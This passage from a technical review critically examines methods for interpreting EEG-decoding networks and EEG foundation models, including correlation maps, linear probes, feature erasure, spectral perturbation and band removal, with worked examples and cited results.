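Measuring the response of filters is also worthwhile when their frequency band is supposedly known. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) describe their own model, whose 64 first-layer filters were meant to cover 2 to 100 Hz. The code divided by the sampling rate one time too many, so all 64 filters passed only frequencies below 1 Hz. The 8–30 Hz range held 14% of the power in the input but only 0.58% after the filters. The error was not apparent from accuracy, since replacing an ordinary convolution with these filters during development had raised the model's AUC on imagined movements from 0.538 to 0.715.

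### Agreement that the design guarantees

Some matches with known physiology would occur whatever the network had learned. For example, if a designer restricts the first-layer filters to 8–13 Hz, those filters will show an alpha peak after training on any data, even data with shuffled labels.

The shallow ConvNet's later values are similarly guaranteed to be log power, even when its weights are random, so finding that its units follow band power is not evidence of learning. The frequencies and electrodes it selects are still informative, because training determines them. Showing that the deep ConvNet computes power would itself be a finding, because its architecture doesn't guarantee this. However, its exponential linear units make it respond somewhat to band power even with random weights, so measuring what it has learned requires comparing it with an untrained network.

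### Correlation maps

Schirrmeister and colleagues built this comparison into their correlation maps. They computed a map for each layer and frequency band as follows.

1. Band-pass filter each electrode's signal and average its squared envelope, as for the envelope-class map, but over a window as long as the layer's receptive field. This is the stretch of input that can affect one unit.
2. Feed the original, unfiltered signal to the network and record the layer's outputs.
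3. For each electrode and each convolutional filter in the layer, correlate the averaged band power with the outputs over all positions and trials.
4. Take absolute values and average them over the layer's filters.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with an untrained network of the same design and subtract the result.
6. Average the maps over people.

For one person, the value at electrode $e$ in band $b$ is

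$$M(e,b) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \left|\mathrm{corr}(P_{e,b},\, y_f^{\text{trained}})\right| - \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \left|\mathrm{corr}(P_{e,b},\, y_f^{\text{untrained}})\right|$$

where $P_{e,b}$ is the averaged band power and $y_f$ is the output of filter $f$ out of $F$. The absolute values are necessary because a unit can encode alpha power by rising with it or by falling with it, and the two would otherwise cancel.

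Suppose that alpha power's mean absolute correlation with the trained units is 0.30 at C3 and 0.25 over the visual cortex, so both places look important. If the untrained network gives 0.10 and 0.24, subtracting these values leaves 0.20 at C3 and 0.01 over the visual cortex. The map therefore shows where training strengthened the encoding. A value near zero does not mean that the network lacks the information, since it may use a rhythm that random filters already pass on. A single untrained network is one random draw, so averaging over several would give a steadier baseline.

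In the deep ConvNet, the maps grew stronger from block to block. By the last block they closely resembled the envelope-class maps, which are computed without a network. Schirrmeister and colleagues also show the correlations across the whole spectrum for one person, at an electrode over the right motor cortex. Training raised these correlations in the alpha and beta ranges and, more weakly, around 75 Hz.

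### Units that encode only the class

This resemblance has a less interesting explanation. Let $c$ be 1 during right-hand trials and 0 otherwise. If a unit's output $y$ follows the class and has no other connection to band power $P$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(P, y) = \mathrm{corr}(P, c)\times \mathrm{corr}(y, c)$$

In the previous section's invented example, alpha power at C3 had a correlation of −0.22 with the right-hand class. A unit in a network that decodes only eye movements could have an output with a correlation of 0.9 with that class. Its correlation with alpha power at C3 would then be 0.9 × −0.22, or about −0.20. The correlations for a layer of such units would have the same spatial pattern as the envelope-class maps, even though the network never responds to alpha.

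Schirrmeister and colleagues recognised this possibility and found that the correlation between each layer's units and the labels rose almost linearly with depth. The maps of the last layers are therefore weak evidence that the network encodes band power as such. Earlier layers offer a better test because their units correlate less with the labels, but their maps are also fainter.

A better solution is to compute the correlations within trials. The label is constant during a trial, so a unit that encodes only the label cannot track changes in alpha power over that time. Schirrmeister and colleagues joined all the trials together before correlating, but they note that the method could separate changes within trials from differences between them.

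Random changes to the input also avoid the problem, because they have no relation to the label. Hartmann and colleagues trained the deep ConvNet on each of the 14 people in the High-Gamma Dataset and then altered the recordings. In one test, they multiplied the amplitude at each frequency and electrode by a random factor close to 1. In the other, they shifted the phase at each frequency by a random amount, equal at all electrodes. A unit that encodes amplitude should respond to the amplitude change but not to the phase shift.

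Units in the first block responded to the phase of alpha, beta and high gamma, and hardly at all to amplitude. The response to phase disappeared for high gamma in the second block, for beta in the third and for alpha in the fourth. For each band, the response to amplitude levelled off in the same block. By the last block, the network had turned oscillations into something close to band power.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this as the blocks specializing in the classical frequency bands, but the order may come from the network's design. Each pooling step keeps one value in three, so the sampling rate drops from 250 Hz to about 83, 28 and 9 Hz at the start of the second, third and fourth blocks. Sampled signals can represent oscillations only up to half the sampling rate, so the limits are about 42, 14 and 5 Hz. High gamma lies above the first limit, nearly all of beta above the second,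 and alpha above the third. Training may still have contributed, because in four people the response to alpha phase had already disappeared in the third block, where the sampling rate was still high enough to represent alpha. Testing an untrained network with the same pooling would show how much of the order comes from training.

### Probing foundation models for 63 features

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) extends the search from band power to 63 features traditionally calculated from EEG. Sixteen are spectral, such as log band power and the ratio of theta to alpha. The others describe the waveform, changes in the envelope over time, signal complexity, coupling between frequencies and relations between electrodes. The researchers tested three models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, on five tasks, which gave 945 cases, one for each combination of model,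 task and feature. The tasks were detecting depression, detecting stress, staging sleep, detecting seizures in the Siena dataset, and classifying recordings in TUSL, a dataset of seizures and abnormal slowing.

The researchers used linear probes, which are simple models that try to predict a feature from a network's internal activity. Let $h_i$ be a layer's activity for recording $i$, which in this study is a list of 200 numbers, and let $z_i$ be the value of the feature. After centring both, ridge regression finds the weights

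$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert z_i - W^\top h_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The researchers fitted a probe to each of 12 layers, chose the best layer on validation data and scored it by $R^2$, the share of the feature's variation that the probe predicts.

By their criteria, the models encoded the feature in 847 of the 945 cases (89.6%). The $R^2$ threshold was only 0.04 (a correlation of about 0.2), provided that the score exceeded those for shuffled and random targets by 0.01, but the median $R^2$ for the spectral features was between 0.7 and 0.85. The best layer also had to beat the second best by 0.002, which is oddly strict because a feature that two neighbouring layers encode equally well would fail. Some of the 98 cases classed as not encoded may therefore be encoded.

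These probes cannot test whether a rhythm is in the right place, because the researchers reduced each electrode-level feature to six statistics over all electrodes, such as the mean and the maximum. Alpha power that is low at C3 and high at C4 gives the same six numbers as the reverse. This would remove the difference between left-hand and right-hand movement.

The researchers' conclusion that the models recovered the features "without any inductive bias toward hand-crafted features" is hard to accept for band power, because CBraMod and CSBrain calculate an energy spectrum as part of their input processing, and LaBraM's training target includes Fourier amplitudes. The shuffled and random targets show that the probes found real information, but only probing an untrained copy of each model could show whether that information came from pretraining.

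Jeon and colleagues probed pretrained and untrained copies of five public foundation models, including LaBraM and CBraMod, and of their own model. Their probes predicted task labels rather than band power, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether the networks encode band power. On sleep staging and emotion recognition, the untrained copies matched or beat the pretrained versions for half of the models. In their own model, an early stage scored 0.708 on imagined movements, while the output scored only 0.507. The untrained copy had the same early peak.

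For imagined movement and emotion, no model's probe beat a classifier given log power in five bands. Training the whole models did not always help. On BCI Competition IV 2a, tested on participants not in the training data, the band-power classifier reached 48–49% accuracy, while the best fully trained foundation model reached 35%. Jeon and colleagues also found that choosing the best layer by its test score inflates that score by 0.034 on average. The 63-feature study avoided this by using validation data to choose layers.

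### Erasing a feature

Avramidis and colleagues found that LaBraM encodes electrode labels but makes little use of them when classifying imagined movements. Scrambling the labels changed the model's internal activity greatly but its accuracy very little. To test whether a network uses the features it encodes, the 63-feature study removed each encoded feature from the layer where the probe had decoded it best, ran the rest of the network unchanged and measured how far the task score fell.

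The method starts from the covariance between the layer's activity and the feature:

$$\Sigma_{hz} = \mathbb{E}\left[(h-\mu_h)(z-\mu_z)^\top\right] = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are the directions of activity that vary together with the feature, and $S$ holds the strength of each. Keeping the columns $U_r$ with non-negligible strength, the eraser replaces the activity $h$ with

$$h' = h - U_r U_r^\top (h - \mu_h)$$

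so that activity along those directions stays at its mean. The researchers counted a feature as used if the drop in score was significantly above zero, after correction for testing 63 features, and larger than the drop from erasing a random set of directions.

By this standard, the models used the feature in 648 cases (68.6%) and encoded it without using it in 199 (21.1%). Spectral features counted as used in 189 of 240 cases (79%), compared with 65% for all other features combined. The only other family with a similar rate was coupling between frequencies, at 60 of 75 cases (80%). All 16 spectral features counted as used in all three models for sleep staging, but only one did in CSBrain for stress detection.

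### Why a drop in score can mislead

Erasure has the same weakness as the correlation maps. Suppose that the rest of the network is linear and computes an output $y = r^\top h$, and that the feature is a single number. Write $s$ for $\Sigma_{hz}$, which is then a single direction. After erasure the output is

$$y' = y - \frac{r^\top s}{s^\top s}\; s^\top (h-\mu_h)$$

The factor $r^\top s$ is the covariance between the output and the feature, so the output changes whenever the two are correlated, for whatever reason. If the feature differs between the classes, the output of any good classifier will usually correlate with it.

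A layer could have two units, one carrying an eye signal $m$ and the other carrying alpha power $a$, both with variance 1. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, and they are related only through the label, so their correlation with each other is 0.5. The rest of the network uses only the eye signal. Erasing alpha power changes the network's output from $m$ to $0.8m - 0.4a$, and the output's correlation with the label falls from 0.71 to 0.41. The test would therefore count alpha power as used, although the rest of the network does not use it.

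Any linear eraser that uses the overall covariance will produce this result, because $m - 0.5a$ and its multiples are the only combinations of the two units that do not correlate with $a$. Estimating the covariance separately within each class would solve the problem here, because the two signals are unrelated within a class and the eraser would leave the eye signal unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies this kind of constraint within each task class to the embeddings of foundation models.

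The study's eraser is also only an approximation. The original method, from *LEACE* (2023), makes the covariance with the feature exactly zero while changing the activity as little as possible:

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hh}^{1/2}\, \tilde{U}\tilde{U}^\top\, \Sigma_{hh}^{-1/2} (h-\mu_h)$$

It uses the covariance of the activity, $\Sigma_{hh}$, to rescale the activity so that all directions vary equally and independently. It then removes the feature's directions $\tilde{U}$ and undoes the rescaling. The 63-feature study skipped the rescaling. Its eraser also brings the covariance between the activity and the feature to zero if it covers all the relevant directions, but it removes all activity along them, including activity unrelated to the feature.

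This extra damage makes the random directions an easy comparison to beat. The layer's activity tends to vary a lot along the directions in $\Sigma_{hz}$, whereas a random direction in a 200-dimensional layer accounts for 0.5% of the variation on average. Erasing a shuffled version of the feature is a fairer control, because its directions also tend to be high-variance ones. The researchers ran this control but left it out of their criterion for whether a feature is used, so a feature could meet the criterion even if erasing its shuffled version did as much harm.

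Some results suggest that the standard for counting a feature as used was too lenient. With LaBraM on the Siena data, all 63 features met it. On TUSL, erasing any one of five features lowered LaBraM's score from 0.700 to about 0.171, below the 0.398 scored by a classifier trained on random numbers. The erasure seems to have disrupted the whole network rather than removed one piece of information.

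The test could also miss features that the network uses, including some of the 199 classed as "encoded only". The eraser removes only what a linear probe could read, and later layers might recover a feature nonlinearly.

### Features that overlap

The count of 648 also includes redundant features. For example, the log ratio of theta to alpha power is the difference between two other features in the list, log theta power and log alpha power. When features correlate strongly, their erasers remove nearly the same directions, so if the network depends on any one of them, all of them count as used.

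The researchers checked for overlap within each family by grouping features whose correlation was at least 0.8 and keeping only the one with the largest effect in each group. The average effect of each family barely changed, but the check did not alter which features counted as used, and it could not detect overlap between families. The study puts signal variance in the waveform family, although it is about equal to total power. The time-frequency family includes the variance of wavelet components, and at the study's sampling rate of 200 Hz, one of these components covers roughly 6–12 Hz, which is mostly alpha. Part of what the study credits to other families is therefore band power.

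### How much the features explain

Finally, the researchers asked how well the features that counted as used could replace the model. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those features and calculated a closure ratio:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{\text{score of the features} - \text{score of random numbers}}{\text{score of the model} - \text{score of random numbers}}$$

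For depression with CSBrain, the features scored 0.984, the model 0.998 and random numbers 0.477, so the features recovered 0.507 / 0.521, or about 97%, of the model's advantage over random numbers. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, they recovered 79.3% on average, with averages of about 99% for depression and 56% for stress. The researchers suggest that the remainder reflects signal properties that nobody has named yet, or nonlinear combinations of known ones.

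Random numbers are a very weak baseline because they score at about chance, so any informative features would recover much of the advantage, whether or not the model uses them. The study also reports scores for a classifier given only log power in five bands, which the researchers chose without looking at any network. Putting those scores into the same formula gives the right-hand column below.

| Task | Features counted as used | Power in five bands |
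|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizures (Siena) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Seizures and slowing (TUSL) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Band power alone does slightly better on average than the features that erasure selected. The selected features are clearly better only on sleep staging. On TUSL, they probably do worse because of overfitting, since the classifier used more than 200 numbers per recording and had only 109 training examples. The low closure on that task is therefore poor evidence that the models found something new.

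The researchers report that replacing the selected features with the same number chosen at random from the 63 lowered closure by 0.05 to 0.15 in every combination. This cannot be right for LaBraM on the Siena data, where all 63 features had been selected and a random choice of 63 would give the same set. If the figure holds elsewhere, selection by erasure helped a little, but most of the closure came from features that would have predicted the label anyway. A high closure ratio therefore leaves open the same question as the similar accuracies of FBCSP and the ConvNets.

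## Changing the input's spectrum to see what the network uses

Researchers can alter the recording instead of erasing a feature inside the network. Because the network stays the same, any change in the output is caused by the alteration. Schirrmeister and colleagues made many small random changes to the amplitudes in their recordings. Most later studies remove a whole frequency band, which is simpler but creates signals unlike any real EEG.

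### The perturbation algorithm

The method needs a trained network and its training trials.

1. Apply a Fourier transform to each trial, which gives an amplitude and a phase for every electrode and frequency.
2. Add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the amplitudes, and keep the phases.
3. Turn the result back into a signal with the inverse transform.
4. Run the network on the original and the altered trial, and record how much the output for each class changes. These are the outputs before the softmax, the final step that converts them into probabilities.
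5. Repeat with new noise, for 400 perturbations in all.
6. For each electrode, frequency and class, correlate the added noise with the change in output.

Averaging the correlations over the frequencies in a band gives one value per electrode and class, and these values form a perturbation map. A negative alpha value at C3 for the right hand means a higher alpha amplitude there lowers the output for "right hand". Event-related desynchronization predicts this negative sign.

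Measuring the change in probabilities would miss much of the network's response. If the network gives a class a probability of 0.999, raising that class's output before the softmax by 0.1 raises the probability by only about 0.0001. But the outputs before the softmax can also change without affecting the decision, because adding the same amount to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. An electrode could therefore stand out in all four classes' maps and have no influence on which class the network predicts, so the differences between the maps are a better guide to its influence.

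### What the correlation measures

For small changes, we can treat the network as approximately linear. Let $p_j$ be the noise added to amplitude $j$, where each $j$ is one combination of electrode and frequency, and let $b_j$ be the change in output per unit of amplitude. Then

$$\Delta y = \sum_j b_j\, p_j$$

If the noise terms are independent with standard deviations $s_j$, the covariance of $p_i$ with $\Delta y$ is $b_i s_i^2$, because all other terms drop out. The variance of $\Delta y$ is $\sum_j b_j^2 s_j^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

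$$\mathrm{corr}(p_i, \Delta y) = \frac{b_i\, s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2 s_j^2}}$$

The squares of these correlations add up to 1, so each square is one amplitude's share of the variation that the noise causes in the output. These shares don't measure effect size, because the map would look the same if every $b_j$ were ten times smaller. A network that barely responds to amplitudes could have the same map as one that depends on them entirely, so researchers should also report how much the output changed.

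A four-second trial at 250 Hz has 501 frequencies, so 128 electrodes give about 64,000 amplitudes. If all of them mattered equally, each correlation would be only about 0.004. Perturbing each of about 880 training trials 400 times, with separate noise for each trial, gives 352,000 pairs of values and a random error of about 0.0017 per correlation. Averaging over the 25 frequencies between 7 and 13 Hz reduces the error to about 0.0003, so a band average can be reliable even if its individual values are not.

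The correlation captures only the linear part of the response. If the output rose whenever an amplitude moved in either direction from its usual value, the correlation would be near zero. The same would happen if increasing an amplitude raised the output in half of the trials and lowered it in the other half.

*Perturbation Visualization*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis, describes a faster way to estimate $b_j$, which it credits to Klaus-Robert Müller. A single forward and backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every amplitude. The gradient agrees with the random perturbations if the network is close to linear around the trial. If the output is jagged at that point but follows a clear trend over a wider range, the perturbations are more informative.

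### Additive and multiplicative noise

Schirrmeister and colleagues added noise of the same size at every frequency, but EEG amplitudes are much larger at low frequencies than at high ones. For example, if an alpha amplitude were 20 and a gamma amplitude were 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would typically change the first by 5% and the second by 50%.

Suppose the network responds equally to equal percentage changes, so that $b$ is 1/20 for alpha and 1/2 for gamma. With additive noise, $b_i s_i$ is 0.05 for alpha and 0.5 for gamma, and the correlations are 0.10 and 0.995. The map would make it look as if the network uses almost only gamma. If the noise instead multiplies each amplitude by a factor with a standard deviation of 2%, then $s$ is 0.4 for alpha and 0.04 for gamma. Both products are then 0.02, and both correlations are 0.71.

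Hartmann and colleagues therefore switched to multiplicative noise, with factors drawn from $N(1, 0.02)$. This suits decoders that work with log power, such as FBCSP and the shallow ConvNet, because equal percentage changes in amplitude produce equal changes in log power. But for a network that responds equally to equal absolute changes, multiplicative noise would make alpha look ten times as important as gamma.

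Neither kind of noise shows which rhythm contributes most to the network's decisions on real trials. That also depends on how much each rhythm's amplitude varies between trials. For example, alpha may fall by half during a movement while high gamma at the scalp rises by a few percent. Noise scaled to the natural variation at each frequency would come closer to showing each rhythm's contribution.

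### What the maps showed for movement

Schirrmeister and colleagues first averaged the absolute correlations over all electrodes and classes to get one curve over frequency for the deep ConvNet. The curve had clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma ranges. Common spatial patterns, the algorithm FBCSP uses, decoded movements best at similar frequencies.

Additive noise may have exaggerated the height of the gamma peak relative to the alpha peak. The noise is less likely to have created the gamma peak, because EEG amplitudes fall smoothly at high frequencies, so a network with no frequency preference would show a smooth trend there rather than a peak.

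The signs also matched the predictions. Higher alpha and beta amplitudes raised the output for rest, and higher gamma amplitudes lowered it. For the three movements, higher amplitudes between 20 and 30 Hz lowered the output. The scalp maps for the hands and feet showed effects in the expected locations, and in the gamma band, higher amplitudes on the side opposite the hand raised that hand's output. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe this as the first such map of high gamma from a decoder of scalp EEG. The network may use the side of the scalp on the same side as the moving hand to cancel noise common to both sides, so a positive alpha value there does not mean that alpha rises there.

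These results go further than the correlation maps in the previous section by showing that the network uses amplitudes in the expected bands, with the expected sign and a different pattern for each class. The method tests amplitudes only against one another, so it does not show whether the network relies on them more than on slow voltage shifts or eye movements.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also checked that the noise did not make the network misclassify the trials, as small changes to an input sometimes do. Accuracy on the perturbed trials always stayed above 99.5% of the original. The scale of the Fourier transform determines how demanding this check is. If they used the unscaled transform from the first section, noise with variance 1 in all amplitudes adds only about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03 µV, to a signal of 1,000 samples, compared with up to 0.6 µV of noise from their amplifier. Such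 small changes would be unlikely to affect accuracy, and the maps would describe the network's response to changes far smaller than those that movement causes.

The noise also varies independently between electrodes, whereas during movement a weaker alpha source lowers the amplitude at many electrodes at once. It varies independently between frequencies too, so increases and decreases within the alpha band mostly cancel out. To predict how the network responds to real desynchronization, one has to add up many small effects and assume that they grow in proportion to the change in amplitude.

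### Shifting the phase

Phase needs a separate test. Hartmann and colleagues shifted the phase equally at all electrodes to preserve the timing between them. Such a shift moves a phase-sensitive filter's output earlier or later but hardly changes its average, so they correlated each filter's output before the shift with its output afterwards.

If a filter's output is the pure oscillation $\cos(2\pi f t)$, a shift by $\delta$ gives a correlation of $\cos\delta$. This is 1 for no shift, 0 for a quarter of a cycle and −1 for half a cycle. If the output depends only on the amplitude, the correlation stays at 1. *Perturbation Visualization* illustrates this with two simulated filters, whose correlations are −0.94 and 0.97.

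Hartmann and colleagues then correlated these values with the shifts. They do not specify whether they used signed shifts or only their size, but only the size can work. Shifts of $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same cosine, so with signed shifts the correlation would average out to zero even for a perfectly phase-sensitive filter.

As the previous section explained, the falling sampling rate may be why the response to phase disappears first for high gamma, then beta, then alpha. Another possible explanation is that receptive fields grow from block to block. The table shows the receptive fields produced by the network's kernels of 10 samples and pooling windows of 3, and how many cycles of each rhythm fit into them.

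| Block | Receptive field | Cycles at 75 Hz | Cycles at 20 Hz | Cycles at 10 Hz | Bands with a response to phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | High gamma, beta, alpha |
| 2 | 156 ms | 12 | 3 | 1.6 | Beta, alpha |
| 3 | 504 ms | 38 | 10 | 5 | Alpha, in 10 of 14 people |
| 4 | 1,548 ms | 116 | 31 | 15 | None |

The result for the first block is guaranteed because the network applies no nonlinear function before that block's output, and a linear filter always passes on the phase of an oscillation. This is why three cycles of high gamma were not enough to remove its phase.

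After that, a longer receptive field allows averaging over whole cycles, starting with fast rhythms. Growing receptive fields alone could therefore produce the order in which the bands lose their phase, even without training. They do not explain the exact blocks where this happens, because the second block already covers three beta cycles but still responded to beta phase. The sampling rate, which also does not depend on training, fits the blocks better, because in most people each band kept its phase until the rate became too low to represent it.

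Hartmann and colleagues also found a clue to how the network removes phase. For each filter, they collected the stretches of EEG that activated it most and fitted a sinusoid to the median stretch. In the first block, the phases of the alpha and beta fits clustered around two values half a cycle apart. The outputs of two such filters, once negative values are suppressed, add up to roughly the absolute value of the oscillation. This sum still fluctuates within each cycle, so the phase disappears only after later layers average over time. A Fourier transform instead uses pairs of sinusoids a quarter of a cycle apart, whose squares add up to a constant. The clue is weak for alpha because a 40 ms stretch covers less than half an alpha cycle, so the two clusters may just be rising and falling slopes.

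### Removing or replacing a whole band

Band removal measures how much worse the network performs without a given frequency band. In *Easy Perturbation EEG Algorithm for Spectral Importance (easyPEASI)*, Nahmias and Kontson (2020) replaced the real and imaginary parts of the Fourier transform within one band with Gaussian noise. Others set the band to zero or use a band-stop filter, which has nearly the same effect.

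The result is a drop in accuracy, which is easier to understand than a share of random variation. But the drop does not show whether the network associates low or high alpha with a movement. It can also be small even when the network uses the band. If alpha and beta both indicate the right hand and the network adds up their evidence, beta may be enough when alpha is missing. Similarly, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain* that testing one band at a time misses the joint effect of several.

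A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. In the first section's invented example, movement lowered alpha band power from 12 to 6 µV². Removing the band lowers it to zero, because this takes away the aperiodic background along with the rhythm. The network was not trained on signals with a gap in their spectrum, so such an input is out of distribution. Accuracy may fall because the band carried information or because the signal is unfamiliar. Using noise instead does not solve this, since its amplitude and its relation to other frequencies may be just as unusual.

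Retraining the network without the band avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it shows only whether the remaining frequencies are sufficient for decoding, not which frequencies the original network used. When Schirrmeister and colleagues trained without frequencies below 4 Hz, the remaining frequencies were nearly sufficient.

The results for emotion recognition look like an effect of unfamiliar input. *CodeBrain* (2025) presents a foundation model whose performance on the dataset SEED-V nearly collapsed when any one of the delta (0.5–4 Hz), theta or alpha bands was removed. The paper concludes that slow and mid-range oscillations are the main carriers of emotional states. But if each band contributed separately, removing one would lower performance only by that band's share, and the three drops could not all be nearly total. Either the network needs all three bands in combination or it fails whenever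 a large part of the spectrum is missing, and the drops alone cannot show which.

Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, zeroed whole frequency bands in the input to four foundation models. On SEED-IV, a similar emotion dataset, LaBraM and NeuroLM were most sensitive to delta, EEGPT to beta and alpha, and NeuroGPT to gamma. The researchers considered the pattern consistent with earlier studies that link beta and gamma to emotion, but these expectations are so broad that few results could have counted as a mismatch.

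For imagined hand movements, several of the models were most sensitive to the alpha and beta bands, as physiology predicts. This evidence is weak because the models performed the task poorly. After tuning, their average accuracies on people outside the training data ranged from 54% to 61%, with chance at 50%. LaBraM, at 54.4%, could lose only 4.4 points before reaching chance. EEGNet, a far smaller network, reached 68.0%.

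### Controls for unfamiliar inputs

Wang, Yang and Coyle recognized that performance might drop only because filtered signals differ from the training data. They tested this on TUEV, a dataset of clinical events, by removing 18 frequency bands one at a time, nearly all 4 Hz wide, from 0.1 to 72 Hz. Only removing the lowest band caused a large drop in all four networks they tried. They concluded that the networks use slow brain activity and that filtering itself does little harm.

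Two other studies removed delta. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) introduces a seizure detector, which its developers tested with band-stop filters. In *Where Does EEG Sleep-Onset Forecasting Skill Arise?*, Amini, Alijanpour and colleagues (2026) trained a ConvNet on raw EEG to forecast whether a person would enter sleep stage N2 within five minutes. They measured skill as the improvement over always forecasting the average rate. The table compares the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of each class's accuracy.

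| Study and task | Result of removing delta | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and Coyle, clinical events, NeuroGPT | Balanced accuracy falls by 8.8 points | Removing 32–36 Hz: falls by 1.2 points |
| Wang, Yang and Coyle, clinical events, LaBraM | Balanced accuracy falls by 13.7 points | Removing 32–36 Hz: no significant change |
| *CaMBRAIN*, seizures | AUC falls from 0.935 to 0.766 | Removing any other band: changes by at most 0.035 |
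| Amini and colleagues, sleep onset | 33% of the skill remains | Change matched in energy: 97% remains |

Only the last control accounts for the size of the change. The lowest 4 Hz usually hold much more power than 32–36 Hz, even though the two bands are equally wide. Removing delta therefore changes the signal far more than removing the control band, and a network that fails on any strongly altered input would produce the same pattern. Amini and colleagues matched the energy, so their result is better evidence that the content of the band matters.

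A large change to the input can hide which part of it matters. Wang, Yang and Coyle also added noise to either the temporal electrodes or the same number of random electrodes. Mild noise on the temporal electrodes lowered NeuroGPT's score by 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the random ones. With noise four times as strong, the losses were 19.3 and 18.7 points. Removing a band completely is also a large change, so it would be useful to test weakening it by a realistic amount as well.

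A network that depends on delta could also be responding to slow eye movements, not just slow brain waves. Eye movements are one of TUEV's six classes. The reported drop is averaged over all six, so it could come partly from that class and not only from the slow waves in epilepsy that Wang, Yang and Coyle point to. Separate results for each class would settle this. The sleep study is ambiguous in a similar way, because one of its two channels includes a forehead electrode, which easily picks up slow eye movements during drowsiness. Amini and colleagues say that their results don't establish a physiological mechanism.

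Another approach is to make the replacement more realistic. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in their 2024 study, train a small network to generate a replacement spectrum $x^r$ for each recording $x$. They also learn a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, which controls how much of each frequency to keep:

$$\hat{x} = M x + (1-M)\, x^r$$

Frequencies with mask values near 1 count as important. Because EEG differs so much between people, the training pushes the replacement towards the recordings of the most similar person in the training data. The method considers all frequencies together, which addresses the objection about joint effects. However, the realism constraint applies only to the replacement. The network under test receives the mixture $\hat{x}$, which may still combine two spectra in a way not found in any recording.

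*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) combines band removal with other explanation methods for foundation models, then passes the results to a large language model, which uses medical knowledge to write a report for experts. The report may well sound plausible even if the network responded to the missing band only because the input was unfamiliar.

### Removing the rhythm and the background separately

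Band removal also cannot show whether a network depends on a rhythm or on the aperiodic background in the same band. Lin and colleagues separated the two by fitting each spectrum and removing either the peaks or the background. They then measured how well linear probes could decode the label and the person's identity from the internal activity of LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE.

Removing the peaks changed no score by more than 0.8 percentage points. This is surprising for Alzheimer's disease, where the accepted marker is a slower and weaker alpha peak. On the Alzheimer's recordings, removing the peaks lowered the scores of the diagnosis probes by at most 0.1 points, so the alpha peak seems to have been unnecessary.

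Removing the background had larger and less uniform effects. Identity scores fell by 10 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod but barely changed for REVE. Mental arithmetic scores fell by 8.3 points for LaBraM, while sleep deprivation scores rose for all three models, by up to 6.9 points. The background may therefore reflect personal traits that help the models predict one label but interfere with predicting another.

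The comparison is uneven because the background makes up most of the signal, so removing it changes the input much more than removing the peaks does. This could explain why removing the background has larger effects, but not why removing the peaks has almost none. The scores also come from probes, so they measure what the models encode rather than what the models would use after training on the task.

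### Perturbation maps of a pathology detector

In *Deep Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for Decoding and Visualization of EEG Pathology*, Schirrmeister, Gemein and colleagues (2017) applied the original perturbation method to a clinical task. They trained the deep and the shallow ConvNet to separate normal from pathological EEG in about 3,000 hospital recordings. The networks reached 85.4% and 84.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for an earlier network that received precomputed band power. A linear classifier on the raw voltages scored 51.4%, about chance, so the label depends on something that a weighted sum of voltages cannot capture, such as power.

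As with movement, the researchers examined the recordings before they examined the networks. For each band and electrode, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio of median power in the pathological recordings to median power in the normal ones. The pathological recordings had more delta and theta power and less beta and low-gamma power than the normal ones. Their alpha power was lower than normal at the back of the head and higher than normal towards the front.

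The perturbation maps were consistent with these differences, and both networks depended strongly on delta and theta. Additive noise is unlikely to have produced this emphasis, because it changes the large amplitudes at low frequencies by the smallest percentage. If a network responds to percentage changes, this would make the low frequencies look less important than they are.

As a separate check, Schirrmeister, Gemein and colleagues compared clinicians' written reports of the pathological recordings that the networks missed with reports of those they detected. The word "small" was about 15 times as frequent in the reports of missed recordings, often in phrases such as "small amount of temporal slowing". Slowing means excess power at low frequencies, so a network that depends on delta and theta power should miss the recordings with little slowing.

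The word "age" also appeared nearly ten times as often in the reports of missed recordings, where clinicians had judged the EEG against what is normal for the patient's age. A few of these reports also mentioned sleep. The networks were not given the patient's age or a note of whether the patient was asleep, so they could not adjust for how much slow activity was normal in that person.

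## Testing for what band power leaves out

Changing the amplitudes in a recording can only reveal whether a network responds to amplitude. A network may instead respond to the shape of a wave, its timing or the delay between two electrodes. Amplitude-based maps of such a network would be noisy or misleading, even if the network used a real brain signal.

### Watching a robot fail

This happened in a task that involved no movement. In *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017) showed five people short videos of a robot arm pouring liquid into a glass or spilling it, and twelve people short videos of a robot lifting or dropping a ball. They trained three decoders to tell success from failure: the deep ConvNet, FBCSP, and regularized linear discriminant analysis (rLDA), a linear classifier that received the voltages over time. The table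 gives accuracies in percent, where chance is 50%.

| Video | Time window | Deep ConvNet | rLDA on voltages | FBCSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 2.5–5 s | 78.2 | 67.5 | 60.1 |
| Pouring | 3.3–7.5 s | 71.9 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| Grasping | 4.8–6.3 s | 59.6 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| Grasping | 4–7 s | 64.6 | 58.5 | 53.1 |

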